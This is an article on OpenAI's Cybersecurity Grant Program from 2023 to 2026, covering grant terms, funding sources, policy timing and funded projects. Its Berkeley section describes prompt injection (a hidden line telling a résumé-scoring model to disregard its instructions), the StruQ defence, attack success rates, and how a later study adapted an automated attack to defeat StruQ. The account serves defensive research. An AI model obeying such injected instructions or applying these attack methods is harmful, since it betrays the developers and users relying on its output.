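# OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program, 2023 to 2026

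## The June 2023 announcement and the terms of the grants

OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program funds projects that use AI to defend computer systems. OpenAI launched the program with $1 million and an open call for proposals. WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Launches Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2023) dates the announcement to 1 June 2023, and OpenAI's legal terms for applicants carry the same date. The company committed another $10 million in February 2026.

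In mid-2023 OpenAI mainly sold access to language models, which are programs that write text or computer code in reply to written instructions. Individuals could use ChatGPT for free or pay $20 a month for faster and more reliable access, an option announced in *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023). Software developers used the API (application programming interface), which let their own programs send text to a model and get text back. They paid by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. The cheaper model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, cost $0.002 per 1,000 tokens at its release in March, according to *Introducing APIs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Whisper*. GPT-4, the company's best model, cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens sent and $0.06 per 1,000 received, and developers had to join a waitlist to use it, according to the launch announcement, *GPT-4*. The wait did not end for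 paying customers until July, with *GPT-4 API general availability*. A security researcher who won a grant in June might therefore have been able to pay for GPT-4 but had no access to it. OpenAI did not say whether grantees would skip the waitlist.

API credits are prepaid use of OpenAI's models. A $10,000 credit is added to the user's account, and each request reduces the balance by the list price of the tokens it uses.

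Defensive security means preventing, detecting or repairing breaches. Offensive security means breaking into systems. Criminals do this without permission, while hired testers have permission and try to find weaknesses first.

### The aims and the attacker's advantage

OpenAI gave the program three aims. The first was to "empower defenders", so that the most advanced AI would benefit them first and most. The second was to develop ways of measuring how good AI models are at security work. The third was to "elevate discourse" by making discussion of how AI affects security more rigorous.

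OpenAI built its case on an old saying in cybersecurity, that a defender has to be right every time and an attacker only once. Suppose, for example, that a company has 100 machines facing the internet, and each has a 99% chance of getting through the year without a breach. If the machines fail independently, the chance that all 100 hold is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the chance that an intruder gets into at least one is about 63%. OpenAI conceded that attackers face fewer constraints, but said that defenders' coordination towards the common goal of keeping people safe is more valuable.

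This answer is pretty thin. Coordination helps if it raises the 99%, for instance when one firm finds a flaw and thousands of others fix it. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes large technology companies doing this kind of work for their clients. But attackers coordinate too. Lohn points out that criminal groups can be large and skilled, and sometimes take direction from the country that shelters them.

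A stronger reply to the saying would have been that an attacker has to penetrate all the defences. If a network has five layers and each stops an intruder half the time, only about 3% of attempts get through. Lohn lists this among nine arguments from the literature for a defender's advantage, alongside nine for an attacker's advantage that include the "one success" argument. Which of the two arguments applies depends on how the owner has built the network. Lohn concludes that cyber conflict has too many sides for a single answer on whether AI will favour offence or defence.

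OpenAI also didn't explain how the saying relates to AI. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains that attackers need to succeed only once, and that AI has traditionally helped defenders cope by letting them do defensive work on a larger scale. In the example of the 100 machines, software that can check them all cheaply might raise each one's chance of holding from 99% to 99.9%, which would raise the chance that all of them hold from 37% to about 90%.

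### The sixteen project ideas

OpenAI's staff suggested sixteen project ideas to applicants, six of which concern building and fixing software. Applicants could build tools that find security flaws in source code, patch flaws automatically, or help an organisation decide which updates to install first. They could also help developers design secure programs from the start, create threat models that describe how someone might attack a system, or move old code into memory-safe languages, whose design prevents a common class of bugs.

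Another six suggestions concern attacks under way or already over. Two are spotting social engineering, in which an attacker tricks a person rather than attacking a machine, and triage, the sorting of alarms by urgency. OpenAI also suggested forensics on networks and devices, better detection rules for malware, threat intelligence tailored to one organisation, and honeypots, which are decoy systems that lure intruders and waste their time.

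Two ideas were to help ordinary users adopt good security habits and to compare an organisation's security controls with the rules it has to meet. Of the last two, one was to collect and label data from working defenders to train defensive AI agents. The other was confidential computing on GPUs, the chips that run AI models, so that data stays protected even while the chip is processing it.

None of the sixteen is about measuring what AI models can do, although measurement was one of the three aims and OpenAI had said the whole initiative was meant to "boost and quantify" AI's security capabilities. OpenAI also said it strongly preferred practical applications (tools, methods and processes). An applicant who followed the list would most likely have proposed a tool.

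### What a grant was worth

OpenAI said it would grant money in increments of $10,000, in the form of API credits, direct funding "and/or equivalents". The $1 million fund could therefore cover at most 100 awards. OpenAI did not set a maximum award or a deadline for spending the fund, say how much would be cash, or define "equivalents". *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) reports that OpenAI gave security workers free ChatGPT Plus accounts, which are a plausible example of an equivalent. One $10,000 increment would cover about 41 accounts at $240 a year each, but OpenAI has not said whether it charged them to the fund.

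Adams (2023) wrote the next day, in *OpenAI Launches Cybersecurity Grant Program As It Warns of "Risk Of Extinction"*, that the sum may seem small for a company projecting $1 billion in revenue by 2024. The sum is 0.1% of that projection.

For a small team, though, $10,000 of credits paid for a lot of use. If a tool sent GPT-4 a 3,000-token file and got back a 500-token assessment, each request would cost 9 cents for input and 3 cents for output, so the credits would cover about 83,000 files. With GPT-3.5 Turbo at its March price, the same request would cost 0.7 cents, and the credits would cover about 1.4 million files. Even at GPT-4's default limit of 40,000 tokens a minute, a team would need about five days of uninterrupted use to spend the credits.

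A credit costs OpenAI less than its face value because the list price includes a margin over the cost of running the model. That margin is hard to estimate. The Information's *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI* reported the company's compute margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated a gross margin that also counts the cost of computing for free users. The third set of figures comes from audited accounts that Zitron saw and reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The last column of the table applies each margin to a $10,000 credit.

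| Source | Period | Margin | Implied cost of a $10,000 credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Information | January 2024 | about 35% | $6,500 |
| The Information | end of 2024 | about 52% | $4,800 |
| The Information | October 2025 | about 70% | $3,000 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2024 | 40% | $6,000 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | August to December 2025 | about 30% | $7,000 |
| Zitron | 2024 | 28% | $7,200 |
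| Zitron | 2025 | 43% | $5,700 |

The Information's measure is probably the closest to what a grant costs, since giving a researcher credits adds no free users. All of the figures date from after the launch and average across subscriptions and API sales, so they are at best a rough guide to 2023. If OpenAI had paid the whole fund in credits and grantees had used them all, the computing cost would have been about $650,000 at the January 2024 margin.

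The cost of a credit to OpenAI also depends on server capacity and on whether the grantee spends it. When the servers are full, a grantee's request takes the place of a paying customer's, and the credit costs OpenAI close to its full price in lost sales. This mattered in 2023, when OpenAI was giving developers access to GPT-4 gradually to balance capacity with demand. Unspent credits cost OpenAI nothing. Under the January 2026 version of OpenAI's *Service credit terms*, credits generally expire after one year, and OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* adds that the company cannot extend the expiry date of credit grants. The program's own 2023 terms contain no expiry rule.

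Credits buy only OpenAI's services, which for the grantee is the bigger difference from cash. A grantee cannot use them to pay a student's salary or rent time on a competitor's model. Some of the sixteen ideas would be hard to carry out on credits alone, because confidential computing experiments need hardware and somebody has to label the defenders' data. Credits also steer a project towards a tool that runs on OpenAI's models, and anyone who uses that tool after the grant runs out may have to pay OpenAI.

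### The legal terms

By submitting a proposal, applicants accepted OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023), so the terms bound rejected applicants as well as grantees. Applicants had to be at least 18. OpenAI had sole discretion to accept or reject proposals and could change the terms at any time by posting a new version. It could also end the arrangement immediately if a grantee materially broke the terms, or if it judged that the grantee's participation exposed anyone to harm or legal liability.

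Grantees could spend an award only on the approved project and related activities. They could not transfer credits, sell them or exchange them for cash, and they had to pay any tax on the grant. They also had to disclose earlier research and other funding connected with the project.

Under the grant terms, applicants keep ownership of all intellectual property in their proposals. OpenAI makes no claim to the results of the funded work, but the terms do not expressly assign them to the grantee. OpenAI may use a participant's name, website, project title and a brief description of the project in its promotional materials. A grantee may use OpenAI's name and logo only to mention the award, unless OpenAI agrees in writing to other uses.

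OpenAI promised that only authorised staff would see the proposals. It told applicants to leave out anything confidential, proprietary or sensitive because the program was for research meant for public release. This rule is awkward for security researchers, whose best evidence is often an unpatched software flaw or records from a client's breach, neither of which could go into the application.

The liability terms favored OpenAI. The company capped what it could owe at the amount of the grant or $50, whichever was greater, so a rejected applicant could recover at most $50. It also excluded indirect losses such as lost profits or data. Applicants agreed to cover OpenAI's losses if a third party claimed that a submission infringed its rights, with no cap on the amount.

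Applicants also had to declare that they were not on a US sanctions list and were not located in, or nationals or residents of, a country under US embargo. An Iranian citizen working at a European university would therefore be ineligible because of their nationality. California law governs the agreement.

### Public benefit and the exclusion of offensive work

In the launch post, OpenAI said it wanted all projects to aim at licensing or distribution "for maximal public benefit and sharing", and that it would give priority to applicants with a clear plan for this. The legal terms mention this intention but do not require grantees to publish anything, and OpenAI did not ask for an open-source licence.

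OpenAI also ruled out offensive-security projects "at this time", which leaves room for a change of policy. Naraine's trade press article, *OpenAI Unveils Million-Dollar Cybersecurity Grant Program*, quoted the exclusion. OpenAI gave no test for telling offensive projects from defensive ones, so applicants had to depend on its reading of a project's purpose. The distinction is hard to draw. OpenAI's list of ideas includes a program that finds flaws in source code, but an attacker could use the same program to find a way in. One proposition about cyber conflict that Lohn reviews is that offence and defence are similar and inform one another.

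### Applying for a grant

OpenAI takes applications on a rolling basis. The form became more demanding over time. In a later version, *Cybersecurity Grant Program application*, OpenAI asks for a plain-text proposal of up to 3,000 words, a problem statement of at most 200 words, dated milestones and a list of relevant papers. Applicants have to name the models they want to use and any datasets they will create, and explain how they will share the results. They choose between a full research grant and API credits alone, and describe what they could achieve at different levels of funding.

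OpenAI says it prefers a small project done well to a big one spread thin. It also invites applicants who have seen AI models fail at security tasks to send the data, which is closer to the aim of measurement than any of the original sixteen ideas. Applicants may submit a revised proposal later. OpenAI had received thousands of applications by then, and it warns that it cannot answer everyone.

In the same form, the applicant acknowledges that OpenAI may already have, or may later develop, projects similar or identical to the one proposed, and that nothing prevents the company from independently developing, funding or carrying out such a project. OpenAI owes the applicant no exclusivity. Companies that invite outside pitches often ask for a waiver like this because they may already have the same idea in house and do not want a lawsuit over it. The form also bans confidential material, so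 an applicant with a commercial idea has little protection for the bare idea once OpenAI's staff have read it, though the applicant still owns the text and code in the proposal and any patent on what it describes.

OpenAI gave applicants little information for judging their chances. Beyond its stated preferences, it published no selection criteria or scoring scheme, and it did not name the reviewers or say whether any came from outside the company. It also did not commit to announcing who had won, how much they received or in what form. Rolling applications made it easier not to announce winners, since there was no closing date after which people would expect a list. The publicity clause already allowed OpenAI to publish every grantee's name and project title, so it could have published a complete list of awards without further consent.

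## OpenAI's other grants and its dealings with policymakers in 2023

OpenAI launched the cybersecurity fund one week after another grant program of the same size. It announced the earlier program on 25 May in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), offering ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in setting up a democratic process to decide what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI reported in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) that it had picked ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. *OpenAI Will Award $1M for Generative AI Cybersecurity Programs* (2023), an article on the technology site Voicebot, described the cybersecurity fund as the company's second grant program in less than a month.

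Later in 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit gave New York University $395,000 for work on ethics and journalism. On 25 October, in *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced a $10 million AI Safety Fund, whose purpose OpenAI later described as developing "AI safety public goods". The four companies had founded the Frontier Model Forum in July as an industry body for the safe development of the most advanced models. In December OpenAI opened its Superalignment Fast Grants, for research on how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves.

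| Fund | Announced | Sum | Payment | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Inputs to AI | 25 May 2023 | $1 million | cash | OpenAI's nonprofit |
| Cybersecurity Grant Program | 1 June 2023 | $1 million | API credits, cash or equivalents | probably the operating company |
| Ethics and journalism grant | 2023 | $395,000 | cash | OpenAI's nonprofit |
| AI Safety Fund | 25 October 2023 | $10 million from all contributors | cash, for OpenAI's probable share | OpenAI's nonprofit, probably $1 million |
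| Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | $4.9 million paid in 2024 | cash | OpenAI's nonprofit |

The cybersecurity fund was the same size as Democratic Inputs, but its basic unit of $10,000 was a tenth of a Democratic Inputs grant. The average superalignment grant was about $352,000, roughly 35 times that unit. OpenAI could therefore have spread the cybersecurity money over many small projects, though few of those grants could have covered a researcher's salary for long.

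OpenAI also ran a contest that autumn called the Preparedness Challenge. According to Carter, a reporter for the technology site DIGIT, up to ten of the best entries would each win $25,000 in API credits, and the winners might get to join the OpenAI team that studies catastrophic risks.

### Who paid for the cybersecurity grants

In 2023 a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc. (now called the OpenAI Foundation), governed the for-profit companies that built and sold OpenAI's products. OpenAI named the nonprofit as the funder of Democratic Inputs but did not say who funded the cybersecurity grants. The operating company, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, appears in the OpenAI grant terms, but only in the address for serving legal papers.

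The nonprofit's tax filings nearly rule it out as the payer. US charities file a financial report each year, Form 990, which must list every domestic organisation that received more than $5,000 from them. The nonprofit reported $2,641,712 in grants in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023. The itemised entries add up to exactly that sum, and none mentions cybersecurity. Seven US organisations received between $100,000 and $110,000 each for projects on democratic or inclusive AI. Duke University received $333,333 for research on AI and morality, and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, received the same amount.

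A few grants with labels vague enough to cover a security project were most likely Democratic Inputs grants too. The nonprofit gave $288,000 to four unnamed organisations in Europe and East Asia for "AI Research", and $106,000 to one person in the United States for "Research Grants for AI Systems". OpenAI explained its foreign grantmaking as support for experiments in democratic rule-setting, and Energize AI, a Democratic Inputs grantee, received exactly $106,000.

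OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 has no cybersecurity entry either, and its itemised grants again add up to the reported total, $7,610,333. Fourteen superalignment grants account for $4,927,000 of this, or 65%. Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley received $950,000 each, and the smallest of the fourteen, $102,000, went to the University of Michigan. The nonprofit also paid $1 million to an organisation called Meridian Prime for "AI Safety Fund", which was probably its contribution to the Frontier Model Forum's fund.

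The nonprofit reported no non-cash assistance in either year, so the API credits came from another part of OpenAI. In the 2023 return, OpenAI said its for-profit companies had given more than $15 million in grants and API credits to nonprofits, "social benefit organizations" and research. OpenAI did not break this figure down. It probably includes any cybersecurity awards from 2023, which would make up less than 7% of the total even if OpenAI had spent the program's whole $1 million that year.

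The operating company therefore probably paid for the cybersecurity grants, though no OpenAI document confirms it. If the nonprofit had paid, its public Form 990 would list even a US university that won a single $10,000 increment, along with the amount and purpose of the grant. A for-profit company doesn't have to disclose this. Outsiders can look up each superalignment grant to the dollar, but for the cybersecurity grants they have to rely on what OpenAI and the grantees choose to publish.

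OpenAI's nonprofit named the American Journalism Project, which funds local news organisations, as a partner in its 2023 return but listed no grant to it in either year. Any money or credits the project received from OpenAI in those years probably came from the for-profit side as well.

### The policy calendar around the launch

SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dined with dozens of US lawmakers the night before a Senate hearing on 16 May and was planning a tour of national capitals. At the hearing, Altman proposed an American or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licences.

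The senators were friendly, but not all were convinced. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, the chair, Richard Blumenthal, sensed a willingness to participate that was "genuine and authentic", and said that industry had to take part "not just rhetorically, but in real terms". Josh Hawley objected to the idea of an agency, saying that industries usually end up controlling their regulators, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Cory Booker asked whether Altman was concerned about a few players having the power to influence Washington. Altman said yes, and that it was important "to democratize the inputs to these systems". Nine days later, OpenAI launched a grant program called Democratic Inputs to AI.

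On 30 May a group of AI researchers and chief executives released a 22-word statement warning of a "risk of extinction" from AI. OpenAI announced the cybersecurity fund on 1 June. Two weeks after the statement, the Center for American Progress (2023), a Washington think tank, cited press coverage of it in advice to the US government.

On 12 June OpenAI answered a federal request for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. On 22 June Altman (2023) replied to the senators' written questions in *Questions for the Record* and said that OpenAI looked forward to helping develop "a balanced approach" to legislation. Journalists also reported in June on OpenAI's lobbying over the European Union's AI Act, which was still under negotiation.

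On 21 July OpenAI and other leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and trust. In August DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build AI systems that find and fix software flaws. OpenAI had also suggested automatic patching to its grant applicants, as one of sixteen project ideas.

### How OpenAI presented the program to governments

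Eleven days after launching the grant program, OpenAI submitted its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department. The comment supported voluntary commitments by companies, as well as registration and licensing for future versions of the most capable models. It described OpenAI's system cards (reports on a model's risks and limits), outside testers and rules for users, but did not mention the cybersecurity grants.

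The omission is not conclusive, because the agency had asked about accountability for AI systems, and a fund for other people's security tools is only loosely related to that. But OpenAI devoted a passage to working with academic and industry experts to measure dangerous capabilities. It could easily have cited the program there, since the program's second aim was to measure what models can do in security.

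In October, OpenAI cited its $1 million Cybersecurity Grant Program in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (OpenAI, 2023), a report to the UK AI Safety Summit on the company's progress since the July commitments. The report's security sections cover protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves and insiders, and rewarding outsiders who report flaws in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI presented the grant program alongside these efforts as a way to coordinate "like-minded researchers working for our collective safety".

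The program was a poor fit for that list. It began seven weeks before the commitments, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI did anything new because of them. It also pays outsiders to defend computer systems in general, which does little to prevent the theft of OpenAI's weights. The bug bounty fits much better because it pays people who find flaws in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI mentioned the bounty in three sections of the update and the grants in one.

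OpenAI kept citing the program at later summits. *OpenAI safety update* (OpenAI, 2024), for the Seoul summit in May 2024, lists ten safety practices and puts the grants under security and access control. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (OpenAI, 2025), for the Paris summit in February 2025, does much the same. Each document has one sentence on the program, which says that OpenAI was funding or had funded outside security researchers "to empower cyber defense". Neither gives any results from the grants.

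### Did OpenAI start the program to impress policymakers?

Some journalists suspected early on that OpenAI's grants had purposes beyond research. Adams read the cybersecurity fund as a sign that the company wanted to add "a responsible, accountable face" to a fast-growing technology. A week earlier, *OpenAI Launches $1M Grant Program for Democratic AI Rule Decision-Making Ideas* had described the Democratic Inputs grants as part of a larger effort to design regulatory infrastructure for generative AI. The security press was less suspicious of the cybersecurity program, and Naraine presented it as funding for research that helps defenders.

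The launch date is only weak evidence that OpenAI timed the program to coincide with its dealings with policymakers. The launch came sixteen days after the Senate hearing and two days after the extinction statement, but any date between 16 May and 21 July would have fallen within two weeks of at least one of five events: the hearing, the statement, the comment of 12 June, Altman's written answers and the White House commitments.

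The program's aim to "elevate discourse" is also weak evidence that OpenAI wanted to shape the policy debate, because the phrase might refer to better research papers and conference talks instead. OpenAI did not mention legislators or regulation in the launch post, and none of its sixteen project ideas was about policy.

The later summit documents show that OpenAI used the program to support its reputation with governments from October 2023 onwards, but not that it created the program for this purpose. The June comment does not mention the program, which suggests that OpenAI may not have thought of this use at first.

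OpenAI had other reasons to fund defenders. Before it released GPT-4, it hired outside security experts to test the model. OpenAI reported in its October update that the testers found GPT-4 could explain some software flaws if the code was short enough, but was bad at writing programs to exploit them. It could also draft realistic messages for tricking people if given enough background on a target. OpenAI trained the model to refuse malicious requests, but it was still selling a tool of some use to attackers, so helping defenders use it well was a sensible response.

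OpenAI also stood to learn from the grants. In a later application form, it asks for data on where models fail at security work. In *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the program had given it "critical insights" into secure code generation and prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. This is OpenAI's own account, written nearly two years after the launch, but it is consistent with the program's original aim of measuring capabilities.

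OpenAI may also have had two commercial motives. The first is that people who received credits could become paying customers. At the Senate hearing, Altman said the technology was already "being democratized" through businesses built on OpenAI's API, so he was clearly thinking about winning developers that spring. The second is that OpenAI could use some of the research to protect itself. One of the sixteen ideas was confidential computing on GPUs, which OpenAI listed in its Seoul statement among the controls it was exploring to protect its own technology.

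The size of the fund fits several of these explanations. At 0.1% of OpenAI's projected 2024 revenue, the program was cheap enough to be worth running for good publicity alone, but a sum that small would also suit a pilot to find out what security researchers could do with GPT-4. The tax filings do not show how the fund compares with OpenAI's spending on lobbying. The nonprofit reported no lobbying spending for 2023 or 2024, but it had only two employees in 2023, so the operating company would have paid for OpenAI's lobbying.

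OpenAI has said little about the awards, which counts somewhat against the credibility explanation. A company running a grant program mainly to impress governments would have good reason to publish the winners' names and results, as OpenAI did within eight months for Democratic Inputs. But the announcement alone produced headlines about $1 million before OpenAI had paid anyone.

No public OpenAI document lists influence over policymakers as a reason for the program, so the claim that it was one is an inference. It is reasonable to infer that OpenAI would have welcomed such influence as a side benefit. Influence is less convincing as the main reason, because the defensive need, the research value and the new customers would have justified $1 million in credits and cash without it.

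If OpenAI did hope to gain credibility in Washington through the program, it does not seem to have gained much. In July 2024 five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman after reports about the company's safety and employment practices. They cited OpenAI's October 2023 update, in which it had presented the grants as progress, and asked what the company was doing to keep its public commitments and how it identified and dealt with cybersecurity threats.

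## The funded projects and what they produced, 2023 to 2025

By June 2024, OpenAI had received more than 600 applications. By March 2025, it had reviewed more than 1,000 and funded 28 projects, less than 3% of them. In its later application form, OpenAI mentions "thousands of applications in previous rounds" but gives no newer count of awards.

If OpenAI had spent $1 million on the 28 projects, the average award would have been about $35,700, roughly a tenth of the average superalignment grant. OpenAI has not said how much of the fund it had used by then.

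In June 2024 OpenAI named eight grantees and briefly described their projects, but did not give the grant amounts. Nine months later it reported a total of 28 grantees without naming the other 20, so anyone looking for them has to search company announcements and the acknowledgments of research papers. OpenAI has also named the software-security companies Socket and Semgrep, which received credits from the 2026 expansion.

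### Configuration, privacy and training

CoGuard, a startup in Kitchener-Waterloo, Ontario, looks for misconfigurations, which are settings that leave software open to intruders, such as one that lets a database accept connections without a password. Security tools usually catch these with a list of rules that somebody has to update as the software changes. According to BetaKit's *CoGuard received funding from OpenAI’s Cybersecurity Grant Program*, the company used its grant to test whether OpenAI's models could write new rules and maintain the existing ones.

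OpenAI accepted CoGuard into the program in December 2023 and paid the grant in February 2024. Albert Heinle, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, would not tell BetaKit the amount. He said the project "turned out to be successful" but gave no figures. CoGuard has a public code repository on using language models to generate configuration rules, which is probably the result of the grant, judging by its name and topic.

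Mithril Security worked on hiding users' data from the company that runs the model. Normally, an administrator with enough access to a server can read what customers send to it. Mithril built a prototype that runs models on GPUs inside a secure enclave, an environment that even administrators cannot look into. The enclave relies on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that can record which software a computer has loaded and sign the record, so that customers can check it before sending data. OpenAI reports that Mithril published its code and a paper on the design, which fits the program's preference for work that others can use. The project is close to one of OpenAI's sixteen suggestions, confidential computing on GPUs.

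Adam Breuer's lab at Dartmouth College worked on protecting training data from attackers, who can sometimes reconstruct private examples by sending a model enough queries. Defences against this usually make the model less accurate or slow down its training, and the lab was developing ones that do neither. OpenAI gave no results for this project.

Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, the only individual among the eight, produced a workshop on using AI for open-source intelligence (investigation based on public material such as social media posts) and a starter kit with free tools. Bernadett-Shapiro offered the training to students, journalists and security workers, with a particular focus on investigators of international atrocity crimes and intelligence students at Johns Hopkins University.

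At MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Stephen Moskal, Erik Hemberg and Una-May O'Reilly studied how far language models can automate authorised security testing. Their research comes close to the offensive work that OpenAI had ruled out.

### Berkeley: prompt injection

David Wagner's lab at the University of California, Berkeley, works on defences against prompt injection. A program that uses a language model typically sends it a single block of text containing the developer's instruction and the data it applies to. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in the data and the model follows it. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the lab, gives the example of a company that asks a model to score résumés from 1 to 10. An applicant could add a line in tiny print telling the model to disregard its instructions and print 10.

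Chen and colleagues trace the problem to an old design mistake, sending commands and data through the same channel. Telephone networks once took commands from tones on the voice line, so callers could get free calls by blowing a toy whistle pitched at 2,600 hertz. Databases had a similar weakness until programmers began sending the command and the user's data separately. StruQ applies the same remedy to language models.

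It has two parts. One is software that processes the input before it reaches the model, putting the instruction and the data in separate sections with reserved markers at the boundaries. The software deletes any copies of these markers from the data and repeats this until none are left, because removing one marker can join the text on either side into another. An attacker therefore can't use the real markers to fake the start of a new instruction.

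The other part is training, since the markers only help if the model acts on them. Chen and colleagues started with models trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They left about half of the training examples unchanged. In about a quarter, they added a second, unrelated instruction to the data section. In the rest, they also put a fake answer before the second instruction, so the first task looked finished. The correct output was always the answer to the original instruction, which taught the model to ignore instructions in the data section.

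To test the defence, Chen and colleagues added the request "Print exactly Hacked!" to 208 inputs and counted how often the model complied. They used two small open models, Llama-7B from Meta and Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral.

| Attack | Llama, no defence | Llama with StruQ | Mistral, no defence | Mistral with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to ignore previous instructions | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
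| Fake answer, using the real markers | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Tree-of-Attacks | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The last two attacks are automated. Tree-of-Attacks uses another language model to rewrite the injected text, with about 100 queries per input. Greedy Coordinate Gradient uses access to the model's internals to search for a gibberish string that makes the attack work, which takes about 256,000 queries. Most attackers won't have that access to a commercial model, so the 58% is closer to a worst case than to an everyday risk.

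StruQ worked much better than a warning in the prompt. When Chen and colleagues added a sentence telling an undefended Llama not to follow instructions in the data, the fake-answer attack still succeeded 83% of the time. StruQ also seemed to have little effect on answer quality. GPT-4 judged Llama's answers better than those of an older OpenAI model 67.2% of the time without StruQ and 67.6% with it. Mistral's rate fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

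A later evaluation by Jia, Shao and colleagues, *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), was less favourable. They objected that a model that resists "Print exactly Hacked!" might still obey other injected instructions. They used many instructions, drawn from seven language tasks such as spam detection and from multiple-choice exam questions, and scored attacks from 0 to 1 by how well the model carried out the attacker's task.

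StruQ mostly stopped the hand-written attack in this test, cutting its score from 0.52 to 0.03 on the language tasks and from 0.46 to 0.10 on the exam questions. But Greedy Coordinate Gradient still scored 0.80 and 0.88 against it. Jia and colleagues then adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient to StruQ by finding ordinary tokens that the model represents in nearly the same way as the forbidden markers, and the adapted attack scored 1.00 on both sets. They ran these compute-intensive attacks on only 50 and 25 cases, but chance is unlikely to explain a perfect score on both.

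They also found that the model became less useful, with its score falling from 0.65 to 0.54 on the language tasks and from 0.45 to 0.35 on the exam questions. The two papers' usefulness results aren't directly comparable, because Jia and colleagues tested a version of StruQ built on a newer Llama model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Retraining such a model for any purpose may account for some of the loss. The change of model is less likely to explain the security result, because Chen and colleagues had also reported that their defence was not fully secure against this kind of attack.

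OpenAI deployed a related defence, the "instruction hierarchy", in its small model GPT-4o mini. It ranks instructions by where they come from, and researchers proposed it several months after the first version of StruQ. Chen and colleagues regard it as a generalisation of StruQ but do not claim that OpenAI took the idea from them. In tests by Jia and colleagues, the simple hand-written attack scored 0.68 and 0.75 against GPT-4o mini, far higher than against StruQ. However, GPT-4o mini kept its usefulness, which matters more to a company selling a general-purpose model.

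### Santa Cruz: language models as network defenders

Alvaro Cardenas's group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, studied whether AI agents can respond to intruders in a computer network without waiting for a person. Most earlier agents used reinforcement learning, in which a program runs through a simulation many times and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. These agents need a lot of training, can't easily explain what they do, and may fail on a network they haven't seen. A language model needs no special training and can give a reason for each action.

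*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in CAGE 4, a simulation from an international competition in automated network defence. Five defending agents each guard part of a military-style network. The attacker starts in a contractor's network and tries to spread, while simulated employees work and occasionally fall for a phishing message. At each step a defender can, for example, inspect or restore a machine, set up a decoy, remove malicious software or block traffic.

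The score measures whether the employees can work. The team loses points when the attacker disrupts a service, and also when a defender disrupts one by blocking traffic or taking a machine offline to restore it. Scores are therefore negative, and a score closer to zero is better.

Castro and colleagues converted the simulation's numerical output into a short written report, which the language model received at every step. The model returned an action and a reason for it. If the software could not parse the response, the agent did nothing for that step. Because each defender sees only its own part of the network, the group also designed an eight-bit message that defenders use to share warnings. Five bits identify the defenders whose areas were the source of suspicious activity, two give the severity of any compromise, and one shows whether the sender is busy.

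Each experiment consisted of two episodes of 500 steps. Against a range of attackers, a team of five reinforcement-learning agents scored an average of −493, and a team of five agents running GPT-4o mini scored an average of −2,547. The GPT-4o mini team was also much slower, averaging 4,705 seconds (about 78 minutes) per experiment, compared with 45 seconds for the reinforcement-learning team. The 45 seconds exclude training, which a real defender can complete before an attack begins.

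The language-model team even scored worse against one attacker than a network with no defenders at all. Castro and colleagues blame the scoring, because this attacker gained high-level access to machines but disrupted only a few. A defender that left it alone would lose few points, although in a real network the intruder could steal whatever it liked. This is a fair criticism of the score as a measure of security, but it doesn't explain why the trained agents did so much better overall.

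The comparison also favored the reinforcement-learning agents, which had trained on the same game. Castro and colleagues did not tell the language models about the scoring or suggest a strategy, because they wanted realistic reasoning. The language models also made plain mistakes, such as attributing a warning to the wrong defender. The study ran only two episodes per experiment and used small models chosen for speed, so it is weak evidence about what a larger or newer model could do. It does show that an off-the-shelf small model was no substitute for a trained reinforcement-learning agent in early 2025, which is a more modest finding than the paper's title suggests.

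Teams that mix language-model agents with trained ones may be more practical. In tests with one language-model agent and four trained agents, OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest of the four models tested but took the longest. It relied on decoys and inspection, and removed suspicious software when other defenders sent warnings.

### Boston: finding flaws in code

The Boston University grantees, Saad Ullah, Gianluca Stringhini and Ayse Coskun, work on getting language models to detect and fix flaws in code. With three others they built SecLLMHolmes, an automated test of whether a model can spot a flaw and explain it correctly. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of running it on eight models in October 2023, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Google's PaLM 2.

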